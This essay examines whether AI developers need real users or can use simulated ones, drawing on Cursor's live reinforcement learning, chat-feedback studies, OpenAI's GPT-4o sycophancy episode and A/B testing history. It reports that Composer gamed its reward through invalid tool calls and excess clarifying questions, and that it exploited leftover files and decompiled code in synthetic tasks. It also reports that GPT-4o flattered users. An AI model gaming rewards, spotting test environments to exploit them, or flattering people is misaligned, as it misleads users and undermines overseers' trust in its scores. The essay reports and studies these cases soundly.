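# Do AI systems need real users to improve, or can users be simulated?

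## What could users supply that a developer cannot work out alone?

Companies that build AI systems improve them partly by watching people use them. A user-facing service, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, is one that people outside the company use for their own purposes. The company sees what they ask for, how they correct the system, and whether they keep what it made. Real-user feedback is anything the developer learns this way. A developer can also simulate users with a program, usually a language model, which is a system that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Forecasters disagree about how far simulated users can replace real ones. The question has become more pressing as AI systems take over the work of building their successors, because a company that could simulate its users well would not have to wait for real ones.

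Composer is a model that edits code at a programmer's request inside a programming tool called Cursor. The programmer then keeps the edit, reworks it or throws it out. Automatic tests can show whether the new code runs, but not whether the programmer wanted a whole module rewritten or only a two-line fix. So Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, tracked whether edits stayed in the codebase and whether users sent dissatisfied follow-ups. After Composer was trained on users' responses, the persistence of edits rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

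Those are small changes, but there is a lot left to learn from. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions between programmers and coding assistants. Only 59.4% of the code that the assistants wrote survived into the versions that programmers saved to their projects, mostly because programmers decided to leave the rest out. Users corrected the assistant, reported a failure or interrupted it in about half of all turns. Yet when a language model rated each session's success out of 100, 87.5% of sessions scored 50 or more. People mostly got what they came for, and did a good deal of correcting on the way. (These were open-source developers who chose to publish their logs, so they are probably keener and fussier than the average customer.)

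### Five things that come with a user

Most obviously, users can show a developer which tasks they want help with. In SWE-chat, the most common specific request was for help understanding existing code, at 18.2% of prompts, compared with 12.1% for writing new code. A developer who assumed that a coding assistant is for writing code, an assumption built into many benchmarks, would have focused training on the wrong tasks.

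Users also respond while the work is going on. The most common type of user in SWE-chat was the "expert nitpicker", Baumann and colleagues' term for someone who holds to one goal and keeps correcting the output. Other users left most decisions to the assistant, and in a small share of sessions the user changed the goal midway. Even a complete specification written at the start would have missed those changes, because the user had not made them yet.

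Verdicts are hard to collect because people seldom state them. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) used a Google model to label about 239,000 user turns from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations between ordinary people and OpenAI's models. The model found criticism in 14% of the turns and praise in just over 1%. For the rest, the developer has to infer the verdict from what people do, which is ambiguous. When the assistant wrote practically all the code that a programmer saved, known as vibe coding, 65% of the assistant's output survived, compared with 56% when the two shared the writing. The higher rate could mean that the output was better or that nobody was checking it.

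Developers can also learn from users that circumstances have changed. Vibe coding rose from under 20% of SWE-chat sessions in February 2026 to over 50% within eight months, so a developer relying on February's data would have been out of date by autumn. Anthropic (2026) periodically samples use of its Claude models for its Economic Index reports and compares each sample with earlier ones.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) gives some idea of how much outdated training data hurts a model's performance. The researchers divided WildChat's opening messages, which date from April 2023 to May 2024, into twelve periods. They trained pairs of models on equal amounts of data, one model on older messages only and the other on messages up to the period of the test. In one pair, the model whose data stopped four periods before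 the test lost 53% of head-to-head comparisons and won about 30%. Messages differed more between places than between periods. On a similarity measure where scores near 0 mean little overlap, messages from different periods averaged 0.54 and messages from different places 0.05, so a new group of customers may change the messages a model receives more than several months would. The models were small, though, and a leading model trained on far more kinds of request would probably be affected less.

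The last thing users supply is revenue. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), a report on the company's filing for a stock market listing. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter. The filing also lists about $895 billion in spending commitments, nearly all for computing. That equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the company is counting on many more paying users. Unlike the other four things users supply, though, money can come from elsewhere. A laboratory with a rich enough backer could buy the same computers without any customers, but it would still not know which edits people keep.

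### Replacing the user with a program

A developer could try to simulate everything on that list except the revenue. A language model can invent tasks, write replies and give ratings. It is less able to simulate changed circumstances, because its knowledge stops where its training text stops. A developer can update it with newspapers and new software manuals without needing users, but a change in people's habits may show up in their use of the product well before anyone writes about it.

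A simulated user is a program that plays the user's part in training or testing. One of the two main kinds is the role-played user, a general model instructed to act as a person. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, note that this kind is the most common because it is simple and needs no data from people. In their plainest version, they tell the model that it is playing a human user and should avoid giving too much detail.

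A log-trained user is a model trained on records of real conversations. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained one on about 344,000 WildChat conversations. Given a short summary of what the person wanted and the conversation so far, it learned to produce the person's next message, rather than the assistant's as is usual. It also learned when to stop, since people tend to leave without saying how things went. In the paper's opening example, a role-played user and a log-trained user bring the same coding problem to the same assistant. The assistant solves it when the role-played user states it directly, and fails when the log-trained user states it correctly but in a roundabout way.

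Only role-played users test the claim that reasoning alone is enough. If an assistant improves by practising with a simulated user trained on chat logs, some of the improvement comes from the people who wrote the logs. Role-play can also rely on real people. Suh and colleagues gave their role-played users goals that another model had extracted from real WildChat conversations, and one variant also opened with a real person's first message. Real people therefore still supplied the tasks, which a developer relying on reasoning alone would have to think up.

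A simulated user can learn its wording from real people but its ratings from another model. The 2026 simulator from Naous and colleagues was trained on WildChat logs, and before each message it writes a private thought, a reaction and a rating from 1 to 5. The logs had no turn-by-turn ratings, so the simulator learned from ratings that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed from the conversations.

Developers mostly use simulated users for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards the ones that earn a high score, called the reward. For a checkable task, such as a proof or a piece of code with tests, a program can easily compute the reward by marking the result right or wrong. A conversation cannot be checked this way. Suh and colleagues let a simulated user and an assistant talk for up to five exchanges, then had two other language models grade the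 whole conversation from 0 to 10 and used the average as the reward. The simulated user and the graders knew the user's goal, but the assistant had to find it out by talking. A model may also raise its reward in ways that do not serve the purpose behind it, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, it may split code into pointlessly small functions to score better on a measure of complexity.

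Train-test mismatch is a difference between the conditions a model is trained in and those it is used in. Models that play the user write rather predictable messages, whereas real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and lose their temper. An assistant can become very good at handling simulated users and improve little with real ones. For coding assistants, the mismatch comes mainly from the user. A developer can copy a programmer's computer almost exactly, but Jackson and colleagues point out that any model of the programmer introduces errors. They give this as their reason for training on live use.

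### Necessary, rate-limiting or merely useful

People who say that AI "needs users" may mean that users are strictly necessary, so a system can never become good at the task without them. They may mean that users are a bottleneck, so a slow supply of them slows the whole process even when everything else is plentiful. Or they may mean only that a developer does better with users than without them.

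If users are strictly necessary, the other two claims also hold, but evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one. The Composer figures show that feedback helped one product, which supports only the claim that users are useful. Showing that user feedback is a bottleneck would require comparing progress with users to progress with the best available substitute, with everything else held fixed. Suh and colleagues come close to that design by changing only the simulated user and keeping the assistant, the graders and the algorithm the same. Strict necessity is the easiest of the three claims to refute, since a single system that became good at the task without users would disprove it. It also depends heavily on the task, since checking whether a proof is valid, for example, does not require a customer's opinion.

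The strict claim still has defenders, at least for work outside coding. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI which automates its own research will not quickly become superhuman at everything else, because the practice it needs comes only from deployment in the economy, among people whose preferences are "unknown and therefore unsimulable". Users in this argument include voters, business customers and rivals as well as people typing into a chatbot. Patel (2025) similarly observes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that whole companies now exist to build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or a spreadsheet, and argues that this effort would make little sense if the models were close to learning as people do.

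Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) takes the opposing view. It argues that data shortages would slow the early stages of a software intelligence explosion but would not keep progress from accelerating. A software intelligence explosion is a hypothesised period in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster without matching growth in computing hardware. Much of the case rests on sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill. In the essay's scenario, AI still learns thousands of particular jobs from data about those jobs, but only after it has become a much faster learner. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether broad use has to come before superhuman ability or can follow it.

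### An early statement of both ideas

Both ideas appear together in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, including one that develops new services, and argues against picturing it as a single mind that rewrites itself. Human goals guide the development, with help from models that predict what people will approve or disapprove of.

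Those models of approval would let a system reason about people's reactions before it had served anyone. Drexler took up a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that almost everything ever written is about people doing things and other people having opinions about it. News, novels, advice columns and court records hold millions of person-years of human reactions, and a system could learn from them what people tend to mind. Feedback from users would then correct the system's starting assumptions. Drexler's list of development tasks includes requesting clarifications and assessing user feedback, and he expects large deployments to speed up learning, since one user's correction can improve the service for everybody. When a system expects people to care about something but can't tell whether they would approve, it should ask them.

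Drexler also pointed out that predicting whether people would approve of an event is different from predicting the event, a limit that applies to any simulated user. A model may correctly predict that people would hate to lose their files and still fail to predict that a certain command will delete them. Drexler also separated two kinds of work that the later camps tend to argue about without addressing each other's points. Basic AI research, on algorithms and training methods, could move fast with little human guidance. Applications need a lot of guidance, because developing them involves finding out what people want. The report does not say how much of that guidance has to come from live use and how much a good model of approval could provide, and in 2019 there were few ways to measure this.

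Balog and Zhai (2025), in *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI*, put far more weight on simulation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI with human-level abilities across a wide range of tasks. They see reliance on data from human interaction as a bottleneck, because such data is slow and expensive to gather, and simulated users as a "critical catalyst" for getting past it. They agree with the deployment camp that a system has to learn from interaction, but they don't think it has to interact with a person. They also think simulated users are already more common than researchers acknowledge. When developers train a model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then use its predictions as the reward, that model is in effect a simulated user that only judges answers.

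Balog and Zhai argue for a direction of research without testing it experimentally. They concede that a perfect simulator of users is probably as hard to build as AGI. If so, a developer cannot finish the simulator first and then use it to reach AGI. They reply that an imperfect simulator can still be useful, and that simulators and AI systems should improve together. That is plausible, but whether it works depends on which imperfections matter. The one they describe most clearly is that language models know too much and answer too well, so a simulated novice doesn't make a novice's mistakes.

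## How does a live service improve a model, and when does it make it worse?

To train Composer, Cursor first serves its customers a checkpoint, a saved version of the model. The programming tool records what people do with the model's edits. From each round of use, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts customers' reactions into rewards. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Cursor tests the new version, because an update that suits users on average may have broken something else. If nothing important has got worse, the new version replaces the old one and the cycle repeats. Jackson and colleagues put each round at about five hours, so a programmer may work with several versions of Composer in one day.

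There is a mathematical reason for the hurry, and it is easier to see in an older and simpler product. Cursor's Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a worked example of a reward for it. Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. It can assign 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns on average

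0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is above zero exactly when p is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward learns when to stay silent, and nobody has to write a rule for it. (The real reward is more complicated, and also takes account of the size of the suggestion.)

To raise the average reward J, the algorithm needs to know in which direction to move the weights θ. It estimates this from

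∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s, θ) ],

where s is the state of the user's code, a is the suggestion, π is the probability that the model makes that suggestion, and R is the reward it earned. In words, the algorithm makes each suggestion more or less likely in proportion to how well it went down. The average E runs over suggestions made by the current model. As soon as the weights change, yesterday's suggestions come from a different model and the estimate is no longer quite right. Cursor therefore has to release the new version and watch again, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab. Researchers call data from the current model on-policy. Even with such data, Jackson and colleagues found the signal for Composer noisy enough to require large batches.

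### How much the loop adds

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions to different groups of users and compares what they do. Kept edits rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and latency (the wait for a response) fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates, the number of users or the number of training rounds behind them. If users kept 60 of every 100 edits before, they would now keep about 61 if the 2.28% is relative, or 62 if it is in percentage points. That gain is useful across millions of edits, but a single programmer would hardly notice it. Real users matter least for the largest change, the fall in latency, because a developer can time a model without them.

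Tab's results look much larger, mainly because the new model learned which suggestions to withhold. Jain reports that programmers accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate, while it made 21% fewer of them. For the same amount of typing, the number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1% (1.28 × 0.79 ≈ 1.01). Withholding unwanted suggestions is a real improvement because they are distracting, but it is different from writing better code.

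The largest published gain among these comes from Tencent, the Chinese internet company. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion model that learns from what programmers end up writing. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the code just before and just after the cursor. Once the programmer moves on, the system takes whatever is now between those two pieces of code as the answer the model should have given. Another language model trims this to the length of a single suggestion, and further checks remove faulty code and passwords. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% after training on 50,000 such examples and five months of work on the system.

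This was a before-and-after comparison, so some of the rise may have other causes. The share of all code that the AI wrote rose less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. Dong and colleagues call their measures "un-gamifiable", but judging by Tab's arithmetic, they can probably be gamed, since a model can raise its acceptance rate by offering only its highest-confidence suggestions. Dong and colleagues also warn that a programmer's final code is sometimes a quick hack, which the model would then learn as the correct answer.

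Still, in the Tencent work, feedback from the company's own staff did much of what outside feedback would do. The examples came from developers at Tencent Cloud, but the improvement carried over to outside customers, who accepted 37.55% of the new model's suggestions, compared with 25.01% of the old one's.

Most of Composer's ability appears to have come from training other than the live loop. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company took Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, trained it further on code and then applied reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. On CursorBench, the company's own test, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. Benchmark points and kept edits are different units, so nobody can divide the credit exactly between this training and the live loop.

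In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead, Federico Cassano, says live training cannot create a model from scratch, because people won't use a bad model and without use there is no feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure for the project, calls live training the "cherry on top". He also explains that simulation teaches more per task because the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and the algorithm learns by comparing the attempts that went well with those that did not. A customer's request gets only one attempt. If that attempt goes strangely, it affects the customer, whereas a failed simulation only uses some computer time.

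The simulated sessions also draw on real users. Cursor chose the tasks to reflect the most common uses of its product, and drew CursorBench from its own engineers' sessions. Even the programmer's computer, which is supposed to be the easy part to copy, is not simulated perfectly. Cassano says the model can sometimes distinguish a fake environment from a real one, and then tries tricks that earn reward in the fake one.

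OpenAI faced the same paradox with InstructGPT, the model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It needed examples of what people would ask an instruction-following model before it had one to offer. So its paid labelers first invented prompts themselves, and wrote others to fit uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's API, the service through which programmers build on its models. Once an early version was available, customers' own prompts could supply the tasks, though paid labelers still made most of the judgments. According to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), OpenAI sampled up to 200 prompts per user account, had about 40 labelers write and judge answers, and tested the finished models on customer prompts that it had held back.

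### Learning from what users write back

When programmers delete an edit, the model's developer gets clear feedback. In an ordinary chat, the developer has only the user's next message. Two research groups have developed ways to learn from that message.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify the user messages in WildChat. It classed 26.5% of them as renewed attempts with feedback, such as a request for more detail. After the fifth turn, these made up 83% of messages, so most messages that late in a conversation came from people still trying to get what they had asked for.

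The team, from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, turned these messages into training data in two ways. In "user-guided rewrites", the model receives its unsatisfactory answer and the user's follow-up, and writes a new version. The researchers then train the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. The model doesn't see the follow-up during this training, so it has to learn to give the better answer the first time. For requests that drew no follow-up, they used "user-based rewards". The model writes 64 answers, and a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer, scores each one. The model then trains to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. Both methods also use a short description of the user's tastes, which a language model writes from that person's earlier conversations.

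The researchers trained a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They compared its answers before and after training with ChatGPT's original ones in the later conversations of 100 users. An OpenAI model judged which answer each user would have liked better. Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons before training, 52.0% after training on rewrites, and 51.3% after training with user-based rewards. Ten people preferred the trained models' answers to the untrained model's 72.6% and 74.0% of the time.

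In one control condition, the model wrote its new answers without seeing either its old answer or the user's complaint, and everything else stayed the same. That version's win rate was 46.3%. So of the 19.5 points gained by training on rewrites, about 14 came without the complaint and about 6 came from it. With a reward model that didn't account for the user's tastes, the win rate was 47.9%, against 51.3% with one that did. On AlpacaEval, a standard test of following instructions that involves no particular user, the two were nearly level at 77.0% and 77.9%. People's requests were useful training material in all of these conditions, and their reactions helped further, mainly in fitting answers to the individual.

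Reactions were also of little use unfiltered, because some users give harmful feedback or contradict what they asked for earlier. When Jin and colleagues trained on all the rewrites, the model gained 2.5 points on the user-based test, compared with 23.4 when a reward model chose which rewrites to keep. By Balog and Zhai's definition, the reward model is a simulated user, so this way of learning from real users still depends on a simulated one. A wider variety of users also helped. Training on data from 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount from 10.

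(The paper also reports better reasoning, with average accuracy on four benchmarks rising from 26.5% to 31.8%. No public collection of people correcting a model's mathematics existed, so the researchers simulated users who pointed to the wrong step, and took the location of the error from existing human annotations. That result says little about what ordinary users would contribute.)

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, manage without a reward model. They rely on the fact that a language model often answers better once it has read the user's objection. In their example, someone asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model replies that yes, water is wet, and the user objects. The researchers then give the same model the original question together with the objection, and calculate how probable each word of its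 first reply would have been with that knowledge. The surplus words become less probable. For each word the training signal is

A = log [ p(word | conversation, user's next message) / p(word | conversation) ].

Training makes words with a positive A more likely and words with a negative A less likely. If a word had a 50% probability before the objection and 5% after it, A is the natural logarithm of 0.1, about −2.3, so training pushes strongly against that word. If the user instead changes the subject, for example by asking for 27 times 4 after receiving a draft email, the two probabilities are almost the same and the model learns almost nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues call this self-distillation, because the model learns from its own probabilities, recalculated with the user's reply included. The method suits chat logs because it needs no ratings and irrelevant replies have little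 effect.

Researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations, which contain about 50,000 exchanges where the user wrote again. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the AlpacaEval score rose from 49.3 to 51.9, a creative writing score from 13.7 to 16.2, and a knowledge test score from 62.5 to 63.3. The 4-billion-parameter version gained much more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and coding questions. Programs and language models graded the answers, so these scores don't measure whether people would notice the changes.

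The 14,000 conversations came from the roughly 3% of WildChat with the clearest signs of feedback. When the larger model was trained on a random sample of equal size instead, its AlpacaEval gain shrank from 2.6 points to 1.4, and its score on hard mathematics and coding fell by 0.6. The messier data did less harm than Jin and colleagues found. When the researchers trained the smaller model to imitate the assistant's answers in the same conversations, its AlpacaEval score halved, to 18.9. Those answers came from older and weaker models, and the useful information was in what people wrote in response.

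The method can only teach what the model can already do when told. A user who writes "wrong" under a proof helps little if the model still cannot find the error. A developer may also be able to supply the feedback. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a very similar technique that uses a short hint instead of a user's message. If Composer calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training system inserts a reminder that lists the available tools, then trains the model towards what it would have done with the reminder. Cursor also used this technique for coding style and communication, where the company's idea of good style took the place of a customer's complaint.

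### Old logs are not a running service

A laboratory with no customers could have carried out both studies, since WildChat is public. Jin and colleagues replaced the assistant's side of the conversations with answers from Llama to avoid training on OpenAI's output, so the complaints in their data are paired with answers the users never saw. Kleine Buening and colleagues kept the original answers and accepted that this makes their calculation an approximation, because those answers came from a different model from the one being trained.

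Neither group could find out how people respond to the improved model. An updated model makes new mistakes, and people who trust it more will give it harder work. Jin and colleagues believe that repeatedly updating a model from live use would bring major gains over training on their fixed data, but they did not test this. Kleine Buening and colleagues did test learning from one reply after another. After only 50 exchanges, their trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. It also reversed its behavior when the user's preferences flipped. But the users were language models with simple, fixed tastes, such as a liking for short and casual summaries.

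These two studies are good evidence that a model can learn from people's words, but weak evidence that a developer must keep a service running for it to do so. Old logs can also be used in other ways, for example to train a simulated user, but they become outdated and cannot supply the on-policy data that Cursor's algorithm needs. How much fresh data helps in practice is less clear than the mathematics might suggest, because Jackson and colleagues did not compare their loop with training on an equal amount of older data.

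### How Composer cheated

A running service also gives the model something new to exploit. Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the call was invalid. An invalid call is little evidence of the quality of the code, but discarding these examples meant that Composer received a negative reward for failing a task and none for making an invalid call. It learned to avoid the negative reward by making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

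The other case was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not be penalized for code it never wrote. Composer began to respond to risky requests with clarifying questions. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, and each one may look reasonable on its own. But nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking too many, and its rate of editing fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward formula.

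Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, because every step from data collection to reward calculation is a possible weak point. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the score contradicts it. Real users want their work done and will object, so each attempt to cheat helps reveal a flaw in the training system.

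The argument has some merit. A customer who asks for a change and gets a fourth clarifying question won't be pleased, and a simulation has no customers. But the argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, a condition that Jackson and colleagues state themselves. Both exploits arose because it didn't. They credit the discovery of the clarifying-question exploit to monitoring, by which they seem to mean watching the editing rate. The reward kept rising even though users were presumably irritated the whole time.

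Developers can also catch cheating in simulated training, as long as a person or a tool inspects how the model got its score. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one type, the training system deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. In one such task, Composer found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct code it was supposed to work without. Cursor caught both with AI monitoring tools, without involving customers. Real users may also expose failures that the developer had not thought to look for.

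### When users approve of the wrong thing

That chance is small if users like the failure. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and everyone had it by the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it put pleasing people ahead of honesty. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

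*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's account of the cause. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. It says the thumbs data probably made matters worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI calls the longer account an early assessment, and it describes no experiment that removed only the thumbs data, so how much that data contributed is unknown.

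The failure of the safeguards is better documented. The new model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test also seemed to like it. A few expert testers on OpenAI's staff said that something felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the test results and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In this case, a few people who thought about how the model should behave were better judges of it than a sample of its users.

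Even so, users helped expose the problem. OpenAI watched early use and feedback after the full release, and within two days it was sure that the behaviour was wrong. The company also says it came to recognise how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had been less common a year earlier and that its safety work had not focused on. OpenAI thus learned something from wide deployment that its tests had missed, but it did so by looking at what people said and did as a whole, whereas the thumbs ratings, used as a score to maximise, had favoured the behaviour.

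Users can also approve of a failure because they don't know about it. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small models (0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters) train themselves every night on the day's successes, and compared different ways of deciding what counts as a success. The users were simulated. Kongsilp did 127 separate runs, which the paper calls "lives", lasting from two weeks to a year.

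Most of the runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy what a customer describes. When the model learned from the true outcome of each purchase, its score rose from 13 out of 100 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When it learned from its own judgments of its work, it averaged 55 after a week and 27 after two. Adding the customer's comments as feedback did not help. In a year-long run with both kinds of feedback, the average score peaked at 52 around the sixth day and ended at 5.

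Kongsilp then handed the decision to a separate model, the reader, which saw only the customer's side. An early version did well with customers who reacted plainly, but a later version, used with customers who behaved more like people, mistook politeness for approval. One shopper wanted loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the reader gave the exchange the top score. In three of the five lives that used this version, the model trained on one to three such goodbyes on the first night, and its score had collapsed to between 0 and 3 points by the next day.

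The next version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result, and ignored the reaction if not. After two weeks, four of its five lives stood at 53 to 60 points. But clear verdicts were rare, so the model got only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the model given the true outcomes. By day 60 the four had fallen to between 9 and 22 points. Kongsilp doesn't know why, since some lives with even fewer lessons had held up for two weeks.

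Reading people more carefully did not help in another test, where the model worked in customer service. A simulated customer asks for something, such as the cancellation of several flights, but cannot see the database that shows whether it has happened. Customers sincerely thanked the model for work it had not done. The reader correctly judged that they were satisfied, but 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in a month. Bad feedback was not the only cause, because the success rate of a model that learned only from true successes also fell, to 13%. About three-quarters of that model's lessons concerned airlines, and it got worse at the other kinds of work.

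These results apply only partly to a commercial service. Nearly all the model learned in WebShop was to complete a purchase instead of browsing until it ran out of steps, and that skill is fragile. With so few training examples, one misread goodbye could make up most of a night's training. Cursor trains on billions of tokens at a time, so a stray thank-you would have little effect. More data won't correct an error that most users share, though. If nine in ten customers say thanks for a cancellation that never went through, a million more of them will only reinforce the same mistake. Code is better protected than customer service because a programmer can run it, but a programmer may also keep an edit with a security hole for months.

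Kongsilp suggests trusting a user's verdict only when the user was able to check the result, and learning more from what people do later. Politeness doesn't affect whether someone returns a parcel or repeats a request. This feedback arrives late, though, and feedback in live training is generally getting slower too. Composer's users now react within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect that as models take on longer tasks in the background, people will check in only every few hours or less often. There will then be fewer reactions, but each will be more informative because it concerns a finished piece of work. Cassano expects Cursor to lengthen its training cycle again for the same reason.

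## How well have product designers predicted what users want?

Product designers reasoned about what people want long before language models could, and for about two decades large software companies have tested designers' conclusions on users. They mostly use A/B tests, like the one Cursor ran on Composer. These tests randomly assign users to the changed version (the treatment) or the current one (the control), so a difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from the change.

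Small differences take a lot of users to detect. By a standard rule of thumb, each version needs about

n = 16σ² / δ²

users, where δ is the smallest difference the company wants a good chance of catching and σ² is the variance of the outcome from one user to the next. Suppose 5% of visitors buy something, so that σ² is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and the company wants to catch a rise to 5.25%. It then needs about 122,000 visitors for each version. A popular product gets these quickly, but a laboratory without one can't run the test at all.

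### Most ideas fail

*Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) reports that about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve, another third made no clear difference, and the rest made it worse. Kohavi (2022), who used to run Microsoft's experimentation group, lists lower success rates of 15% at Microsoft's search engine Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for search at Airbnb. At least one expert had judged each of these ideas worth building.

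Some of the successes aren't real either, as *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) explains. Suppose one idea in ten works, a test detects 80% of those, and 2.5% of useless ideas look like improvements by chance. Out of 1,000 ideas, 80 good ones and about 22 useless ones will appear to succeed. So about 22% of the apparent successes are false, the figure Kohavi gives for companies with a 10% success rate.

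However, these rates understate how well designers predict what users want, because companies don't test obvious ideas. No company ran an experiment to learn that a search engine needs a box to type in. By the time a company is testing thousands of ideas a year, its product already contains most of the easy good ones, and the remaining ideas are harder to judge. Bing (2013) likewise reported that under a third of ideas work in general, and fewer in "an optimized domain like Bing". The gap between Microsoft's 33% and Bing's 15% fits this explanation, although different ways of counting may also contribute. Chatbots and coding assistants are much younger than search engines, so their designers may still have easy ideas left.

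A success rate also doesn't show whether designers can pick the best ideas. *Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes a case where they couldn't. In 2012, a Microsoft employee suggested changing how Bing displayed ad headlines. The change would have taken a few days to build, but managers gave it low priority. When an engineer tested it months later, revenue rose by 12%.

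Asking many experts about the same tests gives better evidence than one extreme story. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) cites a quiz in which more than 200 professionals guessed the results of eight real A/B tests and got 2.3 right on average. Such quizzes usually offer three answers, including that neither version won, so random guessing would get about 2.7 right. Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells AI predictions of A/B tests, so it has some interest in showing that experts do badly. Squoosh also gave 15 experts tests of its own and scored them with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts' kappa was 0.53 with each other and about 0 with the real results.

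The experts shared beliefs about what makes a good web page, but those beliefs didn't help them predict the results. Asking more experts would add little, since the 15 together were equivalent to about two independent opinions. General rules did no better. Dooskin also predicted each result from how often that type of change had won in other tests, which gave a kappa of 0.015.

### Finding faults without users

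Designers seem to do better when they are asked what is wrong with a product. In *User Interface Evaluation in the Real World*, Jeffries, Miller and colleagues (1991) had four groups examine the same software before its release. One group watched people use it. In another, interface specialists noted whatever broke the principles of good design, a method known as heuristic evaluation. A third checked the software against written guidelines, and a fourth went through typical tasks step by step, asking whether a user would know what to do next.

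The specialists found about three times as many problems as the tests with users. They also found the largest number of serious problems with the least effort, according to Jeffries and colleagues. Yet the tests with users revealed further problems, which tended to be more important. Both results can hold because the specialists' list was so much longer that it could contain more serious problems in total and still have a larger share of trivial ones.

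Inspection was good value for money, but it missed problems. In a later comparison on four computer systems for dental records, specialists caught on average half of the problems that users ran into. An AI system could inspect a product thousands of times for very little money, but it is doubtful that this would uncover the other half. If 15 human experts amount to two independent opinions, repeated inspections by one model may amount to even fewer.

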